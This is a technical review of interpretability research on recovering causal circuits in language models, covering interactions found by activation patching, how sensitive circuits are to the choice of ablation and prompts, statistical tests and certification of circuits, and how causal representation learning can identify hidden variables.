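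Many different rules fit any finite set of results, so the researcher must choose which rules to consider. Kadu and colleagues mostly consider cubic polynomials. With two components, a cubic has ten coefficients, for the terms 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a straight line, it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Single patches cover two lines that cross at the clean state, so they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave three undetermined.

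The general formula is for k components with affine connections, where each output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the earlier ones. For polynomials of degree d, the share of dimensions that single patches cannot detect is

1 − (1 + kd) / C(k + d, k)

where C(k + d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from k + d, and equals the number of coefficients.

| Components | Coefficients of a cubic | Fixed by single patches | Undetectable share |
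|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

The formula gives 99.9% for 144 components. Joint patching can determine every coefficient if it tests every combination of four values per component, which takes 16 runs for two components and 1,024 for five.

Single patches miss fewer interactions when the connection from A to B is nonlinear. To go undetected, a term has to be zero along the whole curve that b follows as a changes. For a normalisation such as b = a/√(a² + 1), the simplest polynomial that is zero along the curve is b²(a² + 1) − a², which has degree 4. An undetected term must also contain the factor a, to be zero when the researcher patches B, so its degree is at least 5 and single patches can detect any cubic. The curves for gates and for softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into weights, contain exponentials.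 No polynomial is zero all along such a curve, so single patches can detect polynomial interactions of any degree.

These results assume idealised pairs of components, patched at every possible value. With a finite number of patches, some polynomial of high enough degree always goes undetected.

### Weak evidence in trained models

In a trained model, b does not follow a exactly. Kadu and colleagues examined how much this helps in the 185 runs mentioned earlier, which cover five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run they patched two attention layers from 32 donor prompts, using seven blends of the clean and donor outputs, which gave 448 single patches and 256 joint ones. In all 185 runs, single patching reached states varied enough to distinguish any two cubic hypotheses in principle.

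The evidence could still be very weak. For each run, the team fitted a line predicting b from a and worked out the term that single patches could not detect if the fit were perfect, the counterpart of a(b − a). The mean square of this term was more than ten times larger over the joint patches than over the single ones in 171 of the 185 runs. In 180 runs, the ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen cubic terms. Results were similar in another 12 runs with three attention layers in GPT-2 small, where single patches constrained every combination of terms, but some only barely.

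The team chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the runs share prompts. The ratios also describe how visible an interaction would be if the model had one, so they are not evidence that one exists.

Comparisons between single and joint patching should use the same range of patches for both. The single patches included blends that went beyond the clean and donor outputs by half the distance between them. When the joint patches used only plain donor outputs, joint patching appeared weaker for some combination of terms in 105 of the 185 runs. When both methods used the same blends, this fell to 9 runs.

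### The four-point contrast

To find out whether B's effect stays the same when A changes, a researcher can measure it twice, once with A at its clean output and once with A at a replacement output. Let Y(u, v) be the model's output when A is set to u and B to v, and let 0 stand for a component's clean output (not for zero ablation). The change in B's effect is then

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

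This formula has the same form as INT, with a second component in place of the bypass. In the table above, with u = 1 and v = 2, the rule Y = b gives 2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0. The other rule gives 3 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, because changing A raises B's effect from 2 to 4. Single patches supply only the formula's last two terms.

Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast in the IOI circuit on three prompts, with each of the four S-Inhibition heads as A and each of the three Name Movers as B. Of the 36 combinations, 31 gave usable data. In the median run, the contrast had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The contrast could be larger for individual states, and the largest in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

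The team then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight templates. The contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effects, and it did in all eight templates. These limits are less strict than they look. The first is more than ten times the value already found. The second is about 6.5% of the typical effect, because the range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the earlier runs.

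As controls, Kadu and colleagues paired the same Name Movers with four heads from layers 0 to 3 that have no known role in the task. They required contrasts at least ten times larger than the numerical noise in the computation. All 281 usable runs with S-Inhibition heads met this requirement, but only 111 of 268 control runs did, so it is unclear whether the published pairs interact more than arbitrary pairs would. Even a clear difference might have come from depth, since the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. The registered rule required every criterion to pass, so the team still calls the overall result exploratory.

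Single patches would not have predicted these small contrasts. A cubic fitted to the single patches alone was off by 7.45 logits in the median run, whereas guessing zero was off by 0.010.

The experiment also does not test the arrow from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers. The S-Inhibition heads' main role is to redirect the Name Movers' attention, and forcing a Name Mover's output overrides this influence. The small contrasts show only that later computation nearly adds the two heads' outputs together.

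### Letting the second component respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a measure, cross-interaction, that does include such arrows. It is the effect of ablating two components together minus the effects of ablating each alone. When they ablate only the earlier component, the later one recomputes its output.

The two measures differ on a chain where b = a and Y = b, with both components at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the donor. Ablating A, B or both lowers Y by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The four-point contrast is 0, because the experimenter sets B directly and Y depends only on B. So a small four-point contrast between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers doesn't rule out a strong arrow between them.

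In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Previous Token, Duplicate Token or Induction head have a negative cross-interaction, which is what a chain would produce. The largest in magnitude is −0.503, between heads 5.5 and 8.6. Ablating them separately lowers the logit difference by 1.08 and 1.21, but ablating them together lowers it by about 1.79 rather than the roughly 2.30 expected if their effects added.

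A positive cross-interaction often suggests that two components have overlapping functions. On the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, while ablating both lowers it by 1.107. But the sign can mislead when a component works against the task. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover have a positive cross-interaction, although neither head replaces the other. The Negative Name Movers depend on the S-Inhibition heads. For example, ablating S-Inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that Negative Name Mover 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62.

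*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the same idea to groups. It ablates five induction heads, then the other heads in their group of linked heads, then the whole group, and it treats non-additive effects as a sign of redundancy. As the chain shows, non-additivity alone doesn't establish redundancy, because parts that depend on each other can also produce it. Ablating redundant parts together causes a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, while ablating dependent parts together usually causes a smaller one.

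### Why ablating everything costs less than ablating the circuit

For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating the whole group is the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. With E for the effect of an ablation and x for a cross-interaction, the formula for three components is

E(ABC) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + x(AB) + x(AC) + x(BC) + x(ABC)

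Researchers can also treat a group of components as one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's attention heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the other 118, and replaced the heads' outputs with those from donor prompts containing three new names.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

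The separate drops add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong one once the circuit is ablated. Removing them then raises the logit difference by 1.08.

This complicates the usual test of circuit faithfulness, which ablates everything outside the circuit. The drop of 1.44 measures what the outside heads contribute while the circuit is intact, and even the sign of that contribution depends on the circuit. A graph with one arrow from each group to the output cannot represent this dependence unless the researcher also reports how the two inputs combine.

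### Two kinds of backup head

Ablating the three Name Movers together separates the heads labelled "backup" into two kinds. The table gives the drop in logit difference from ablating each of six such heads, so a negative number means the head was hurting performance on the task.

| Head | Name Movers intact | All three ablated | Change | Change with only 9.9 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 | +0.050 |
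| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 | +0.008 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 | −0.014 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 | +0.060 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 | +0.146 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 | +0.008 |

When the Name Movers are removed, the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly change, so these heads are not backups. The effects of heads 10.6, 10.2 and 11.2 grow or change sign. Head 11.2 changes the most, but a test that paired it only with 9.9, the strongest Name Mover by PIE, would have shown almost no change.

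*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests the response of the backup heads more directly by ablating the Name Movers and then clamping all eight backup heads to their original outputs. Clamping lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57, so at least some of the backup heads must respond to the loss of the Name Movers, although this test does not show which ones.

### The cost of testing combinations

With k components and one replacement value for each, there are 2ᵏ combinations to test. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. The Previous Token head 4.11 had an effect of −0.02 logits when patched alone, but its effect reached 0.44 in the most favourable of the 512 combinations of the other nine heads. Testing the 26-head circuit this way would take 67 million combinations, and testing all 144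 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³. In theory, eight hard experiments are enough to identify the arrows among 144 variables under ideal conditions, but they would not measure every interaction.

| Design for 144 heads | Runs per prompt | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One head at a time | 145 | All interactions between heads |
| All pairs | 10,441 | Interactions among three or more heads |
| The three Name Movers against every other head | 284 | Interactions that do not involve the Name Movers |
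| Random combinations, as in *ProxySPEX* (described below) | About 8,300 | Interactions without simpler parts |
| All combinations | 2 × 10⁴³ | Nothing, for the chosen replacement values |

Testing all pairs is feasible for a small model but can miss interactions among three components. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a rule whose output is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. If the third input is a fair coin toss, the other two give no information about the output, even together. Some standard pairwise scores are then zero. Others are plus or minus 1/4, which looks like an interaction between two inputs when the real one involves all three.

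Testing a known group takes much less computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each head's effect with the group present and with it removed, which takes two runs per head plus two shared ones. The paper proves that the change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with members of the group, including those among three or more heads. It also proves that no score measured one component at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

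When the three Name Movers were removed as a group, the method ranked the eight published backup heads above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Using other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the result depends on knowing which group to remove. The high score is somewhat puzzling because three of the eight heads barely responded in experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores changes in the model's whole set of predictions instead of the logit difference, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

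The evidence beyond these backup heads is weaker. Across 12 tests on four types of head, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head actually repaired.

A researcher who does not know the groups can test random combinations and fit a model to the results. *SPEX* (2025) does this, assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few components. With 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, it needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by also assuming that an important interaction usually comes with important interactions among its parts. The paper uses at most 8n log₂(n) runs for n components, which gives the 8,300 in the table. The method works less well when the added assumption fails, as it does for the three-input rule above.

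Butler and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time, on multiple-choice history questions. They found that it selected better heads to keep than a method that ignored interactions, and that interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in deeper layers. Heads in the same layer cannot influence each other, so these interactions are not evidence of arrows between them and must come from how later computation combines their outputs.

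## Do different experiments recover the same graph?

Two researchers who study the same task in the same model can find different circuits because they used different ablations, metrics or prompts. Some of this disagreement is sampling error, which shrinks as they add prompts, but the rest remains however many prompts they use.

### Ablation and metric

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices behind any circuit faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or arrows, what value to insert, at which token positions to insert it, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices.

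They then rescored the published IOI circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole heads. Ablating arrows instead of heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matches the original hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

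The score even depends on whether the researcher averages logit differences or percentages across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If the researcher first calculates a percentage for each prompt, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averaging percentages also gave substantially higher scores on IOI. A few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

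The choice of ablation can also change which arrows belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled Tracr network that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One attention head uses each character's position, which it receives through an arrow from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the arrow looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the arrow looks essential. Three circuit-finding algorithms had lost points in an earlier comparison for missing such arrows, although all three used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that is correct under resample ablation, all three received perfect scores.

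This arrow exists under the test for a causal arrow, which requires an effect in at least one setting of the other variables. Resampling misses the arrow because it never substitutes a value that would reveal it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar sensitivity in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using seven versions of attribution patching. On the Greater-Than task, two versions that differed in the inserted value and in how they combined scores across prompts produced circuits of 28 and 10 arrows that shared only three. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is clearly preferable on error rate. The circuits for IOI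 also overlapped little, but this is less informative because all seven disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

### Prompts and resampling

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They used the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset at random from the existing prompts, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They drew 100 datasets this way and searched for a circuit in each. In other tests, they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

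The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of arrows in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no arrows in common. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two Llama models.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
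| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 arrows each with a Jaccard index of 0.561 have about 72 arrows in common. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks.

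The effect of a single arrow varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the effects was about half their mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with attribution patching. Averaging over prompts gives a more precise estimate. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 independent prompts and 0.5% with 10,000.

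A circuit can be unstable even when its averages are estimated fairly accurately, because each arrow is either included or excluded. If the cutoff is 0.0100 and an arrow's true average is 0.0101, underestimating that average by 5% excludes the arrow.

The recovered circuit also depends on the strength of the noise used to make the donor run, and using more prompts would not remove this dependence. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings and varied its strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuit they found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at around 0.2. Experiments with weak and strong noise measure responses to different changes in the input, so there is no reason to expect them to recover the same circuit.

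Méloux and colleagues point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since sampling error and poor approximations can also make circuits unstable. A circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits would remain possible even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

### Can different circuits share one mechanism?

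In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model computes. Their main task is copying, where the model should output "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixes the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

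Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. To test whether the differences matter, the team started with the arrows found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If these extra arrows were specific to their own band, they would help much less on other bands.

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
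|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The extra arrows helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own, while the same number of random arrows added at most about 0.03. Patching gave a similar result. In the four larger models, replacing the last position's residual stream with the one from a prompt in another band made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

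A method that could not detect specialisation would produce the same results, so Makou and colleagues also built a case where specialisation exists. They trained small transformers in which the first token of the prompt determines whether to copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. The arrows specific to one rule did not help with the other.

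Makou and colleagues conclude that many circuits can correspond to one mechanism. The arrows shared by all conditions connect most of the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying. The circuits look alike at the level of the mechanism, even when their arrows differ.

Coarse scoring can also make an incomplete circuit score well. Many studies keep every outgoing arrow of any component in the circuit, including arrows that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the arrows shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points. But coarser scoring is not always more lenient. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated arrows than when they ablated whole heads.

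The evidence for a single mechanism in this task is strong, but the circuits are not completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

The result also depends somewhat on the type of ablation. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain on other bands was 97% of the gain on the original band with resampling and 66% with mean ablation, although the difference between bands under mean ablation was not statistically significant. With zero ablation, the three largest models could barely do the task, so that test shows little about them. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, using resampling, again showed broad transfer between bands.

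### How many explanations pass the usual tests?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every circuit. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

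They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit. An interpretation was valid if each unit's activations could be divided into a low and a high range that matched the gate's outputs. Suppose a unit outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A dividing line at 0.3 makes it an OR gate, and a line at 0.7 makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

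The team also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could implement it. XOR can be computed, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms by patching values from one input to another and checking that the network and the algorithm still matched. Both algorithms passed every test, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

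Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figure is an undercount because the team skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four gates had no clear further effect. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

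These networks are far simpler than language models, and their units have no established meanings that would rule out some interpretations. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Researchers could accept many explanations as long as each lets them predict and control the model. They could also require more of an explanation, for example that it account for all of the network's internal states and justify every component it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out in these experiments.

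Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm, which is easier than identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compare the activations. If the models share an algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other about as much as it resembles its own original. On IOI, the score for a shared algorithm averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. The test uses each model's circuit to decide which components are safe to alter, so an error in the circuit could affect the result.

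### Is this an equivalence class?

Makou and colleagues suggest that circuit-finding algorithms sample from an equivalence class of valid circuits. Several graphs pass the same tests and the data give no reason to prefer one, which is roughly the situation in causal discovery.

In causal discovery, only one graph in the class is true, whereas all 85 XOR circuits are real parts of the same network. In the four-node example, the MLP needs a signal from only one of two heads, so a circuit with either head passes the test. The complete causal graph contains the arrows from both heads, so the two circuits don't contradict each other.

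If an arrow appears in every graph in an equivalence class, it is also in the true graph, so a researcher can report it with confidence. The arrows shared by several circuits, however, may not be enough to do the task. In Pythia-1.4B, the arrows found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, whereas those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

Theorems describe exactly which graphs belong to an equivalence class, so a researcher can work out which experiment would narrow the class. Researchers have no such description of the circuits that pass a faithfulness test in a large model. Which circuits pass depends on the ablation, the metric and the permitted error, and researchers know only the ones their searches have found.

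### Testing a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three statistical tests of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score should be unrelated to the full model's score.
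- Minimality: removing any arrow from the circuit should matter more than removing an arrow from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two compiled Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed every test, although the published circuits were much better than random ones.

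These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against that assumption. A poor circuit can therefore pass if there are too few prompts, and a nearly ideal one can fail if there are many. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored 3.01 on every prompt where the model scored 3.00 would fail. Passing does not show that a circuit is unique, since a different circuit could pass the same tests.

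### Guarantees against changes in the prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the set of prompts will not change the circuit. Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Find a circuit for each subset.
3. Keep an arrow if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, such as 95%, and reject it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the final circuit.

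The decisions to keep or reject hold, with 99.9% confidence, for any combination of up to r additions, deletions and replacements of prompts, where r is the following number rounded down:

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

The formula comes from the probability pʳ that random deletion removes every prompt affected by the edits. Then the edits make no difference, so they can change an arrow's frequency by at most 1 − pʳ. An arrow that starts above τ therefore stays above one half if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95, r can be at most 1 when p = 0.6 and at most 5 when p = 0.9, but with p = 0.9 each search has only about a tenth of the prompts.

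In GPT-2 small, certification reduced the IOI circuit from 30% of the model's arrows to 13%, and the Greater-Than circuit from 4% to 1%, without losing accuracy on prompts like those used in the search. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, which probably exaggerates the reductions somewhat.

The guarantee covers the prompts but not the ablation or the search algorithm, so the method can certify a mistake that ACDC repeats on every subset. If ACDC always tested B before A in the four-node example, it would keep A → M and cut B → M on every subset, and the method would certify both decisions. If ACDC instead kept A → M on half the subsets and B → M on the other half, the method would leave out both arrows, although the MLP needs one of them.

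### Guarantees when experiments are chosen adaptively

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a confidence interval for an average score over a stated set of prompts and interventions. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. If the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, the interval will miss the true average more than 5% of the time.

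Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. If the total error rate is δ, the interval after n tests is allowed an error rate of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These rates add up to δ over all values of n, so the researcher can stop at any time, but the interval is wider. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin after 1,000 tests at 95% confidence is 0.095 instead of 0.043.

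Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that have already revealed failures. Suppose the claim concerns ten heads, each chosen equally often, but the researcher suspects one of them. The researcher picks a head at random in half the tests and always picks the suspect in the other half. The suspect then has a 55% chance of selection instead of 10%, and each other head has a 5% chance. Multiplying the suspect's scores by 10/55 and the others' by 10/5 makes the expected average the same as under equal selection. This remains true if the researcher changes the suspect based on earlier results, as long as each choice is made before seeing the next score.

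Asiaee applied these methods to IOI circuits and a small image classifier, and found that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods. A certified average can still hide a rare but severe failure, and it applies only to the chosen mix of interventions. Two different circuits can also both have high certified scores.

### What more runs can settle

A researcher can test for sampling error by repeating the search with more and more prompts. If the circuits become more alike, sampling error caused at least part of the disagreement. If the searches converge to different graphs for different ablations or search orders, adding prompts will not remove the remaining differences.

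| Source of disagreement | Effect of more prompts | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| An arrow's average effect is close to the cutoff | Uncertainty shrinks | More prompts, or reporting the effect instead of "in" or "out" |
| Either of two heads can supply a signal | None | Patching both heads together |
| An arrow carries information that is the same in every prompt | None | An intervention that changes this information |
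| One study uses weak noise and another uses strong noise | None | Stating which size of change the circuit should explain |

Makou and colleagues could not fully separate the sources of variation in their circuits. Their repeated searches show that extraction is unstable, and their transfer tests show that different circuits can perform the same task. They have less evidence that the model contains several independent routes. Removing a circuit's arrows reduced accuracy to below 0.5% in all 75 cases, so none of the circuits left a complete second route outside it. The alternative circuits must therefore share some essential arrows, and ablating several circuits in the same model would help show where they differ.

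## Can the graph be recovered when the variables themselves must be found?

The circuits described so far use attention heads, MLPs and other parts of the architecture as their variables. This is convenient because these parts have clear boundaries, but training does not require a head to do only one thing. If a head carries two concepts that push the output in opposite directions, a single arrow from that head doesn't describe the effect of either concept.

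### Setting a quantity without setting its parts

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a medical example of the problem. Doctors measure total cholesterol, which combines LDL, a cause of heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
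| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A drug that brings total cholesterol to "medium" could leave a patient with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would lead to a very different risk. In passive data from the example's population, 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL.

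The ambiguity is harmless if the risk depends only on the total. In a second version of the example, both kinds of medium cholesterol carry a 30% risk, so it doesn't matter how a drug reaches that level.

The same problem arises when a researcher patches a head and describes the result in terms of one concept. Suppose a head's output encodes both a name and its position in the sentence. Two donor prompts can agree on the position but differ in the name, so "setting the position" can have different effects depending on which donor is used. Only the description is ambiguous, because the patch itself fixes the whole vector.

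Networks may often store several concepts in one unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a single number h could hold two features as h = p − q, where p and q are never negative and are rarely active together. Later layers can then recover p as max(0, h) and q as max(0, −h), with occasional errors. Setting h to 0 removes both features.

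A concept can also be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that ordinary hard and soft interventions replace a neuron's whole equation, so they cannot isolate one concept when its neurons also encode others.

### Recovering variables that nobody measured

Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover causal variables from measurements that mix them together. Its standard model is X = f(U), where U is a set of hidden variables with an unknown causal graph, X is the measurements, and f is an unknown function called the mixing. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to cells, where X is the activity of 5,000 genes and U is a smaller set of programs that control them. In a language model, X could be an activation vector and U the concepts it encodes.

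Passive data narrow down the graph even less when the variables must be found than when they are measured. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which any causal graph over the hidden variables fits the same passive data. Experiments can narrow the possibilities if each one changes the equation of a single hidden variable, even if the researcher does not know which one.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows why every hidden variable may need its own experiment. Its example has two models, with the hidden variables renamed A and B here. The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent.

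| | Model with an arrow A → B | Model without an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | e₁ | e₁ |
| B | −A + e₂ | e₂ |
| X₁ | 2A − 2B | 4A − 2B |
| X₂ | −A + 2B | −3A + 2B |

Substituting for A and B gives X₁ = 4e₁ − 2e₂ and X₂ = −3e₁ + 2e₂ in both models. Reducing the variance of A changes the measurements in the same way under both, so it can't show whether A influences B. To find out, the experimenter also has to intervene on B.

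In the worst case, *N* hidden variables therefore require *N* interventions. When the variables are measured, *N* − 1 are enough. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) treats this as the special case where the mixing function *f* only reorders the variables.

### Why cutting the parents removes the mixing

Suppose the model with the arrow is the true one. In terms of its variables, the other model's B is A + B. A hard intervention gives the true B random values unrelated to A, so the true B no longer covaries with A. A + B still does, as does B plus any other nonzero multiple of A, so the lack of covariance distinguishes the true B from these alternatives.

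A soft intervention provides no such test. If it changes B = −A + e₂ to B = −0.5A + e₂, then B depends on A both before and after. So does the mixture B − A, whose coefficient on A changes from −2 to −1.5. Both look like variables whose dependence on A has weakened, so we can't tell from the data which is real.

Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for linear mixing:

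1. For each experiment, estimate how the gradient of the log probability of X differs from its value in passive data. In terms of the hidden variables, this gradient changes only along the target and its parents.
2. Search for a way of decoding X in which each experiment changes as few variables as possible. This orders the variables from causes to effects, but each one may still contain a mixture of its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes).
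3. If the interventions were hard, subtract multiples of the earlier variables from each target until it no longer covaries with them in its own experiment.

The results in the table are theirs, except the one for general mixing with linear hidden equations, which comes from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. All of the results use passive data as well as experiments.

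| Mixing f | Hidden equations | Interventions on each hidden variable | What they recover of the graph | What they recover of the variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any | One soft | Which variables are ancestors of which | Each one mixed with its ancestors |
| Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft | Every arrow | Each one mixed with certain parents |
| Linear | Any | One hard | Every arrow | Each one up to scale |
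| General | Linear, with Gaussian noise | One hard | Every arrow | Each one up to scale |
| General | Any | Two different hard ones | Every arrow | Each one up to a reversible change of its own values |

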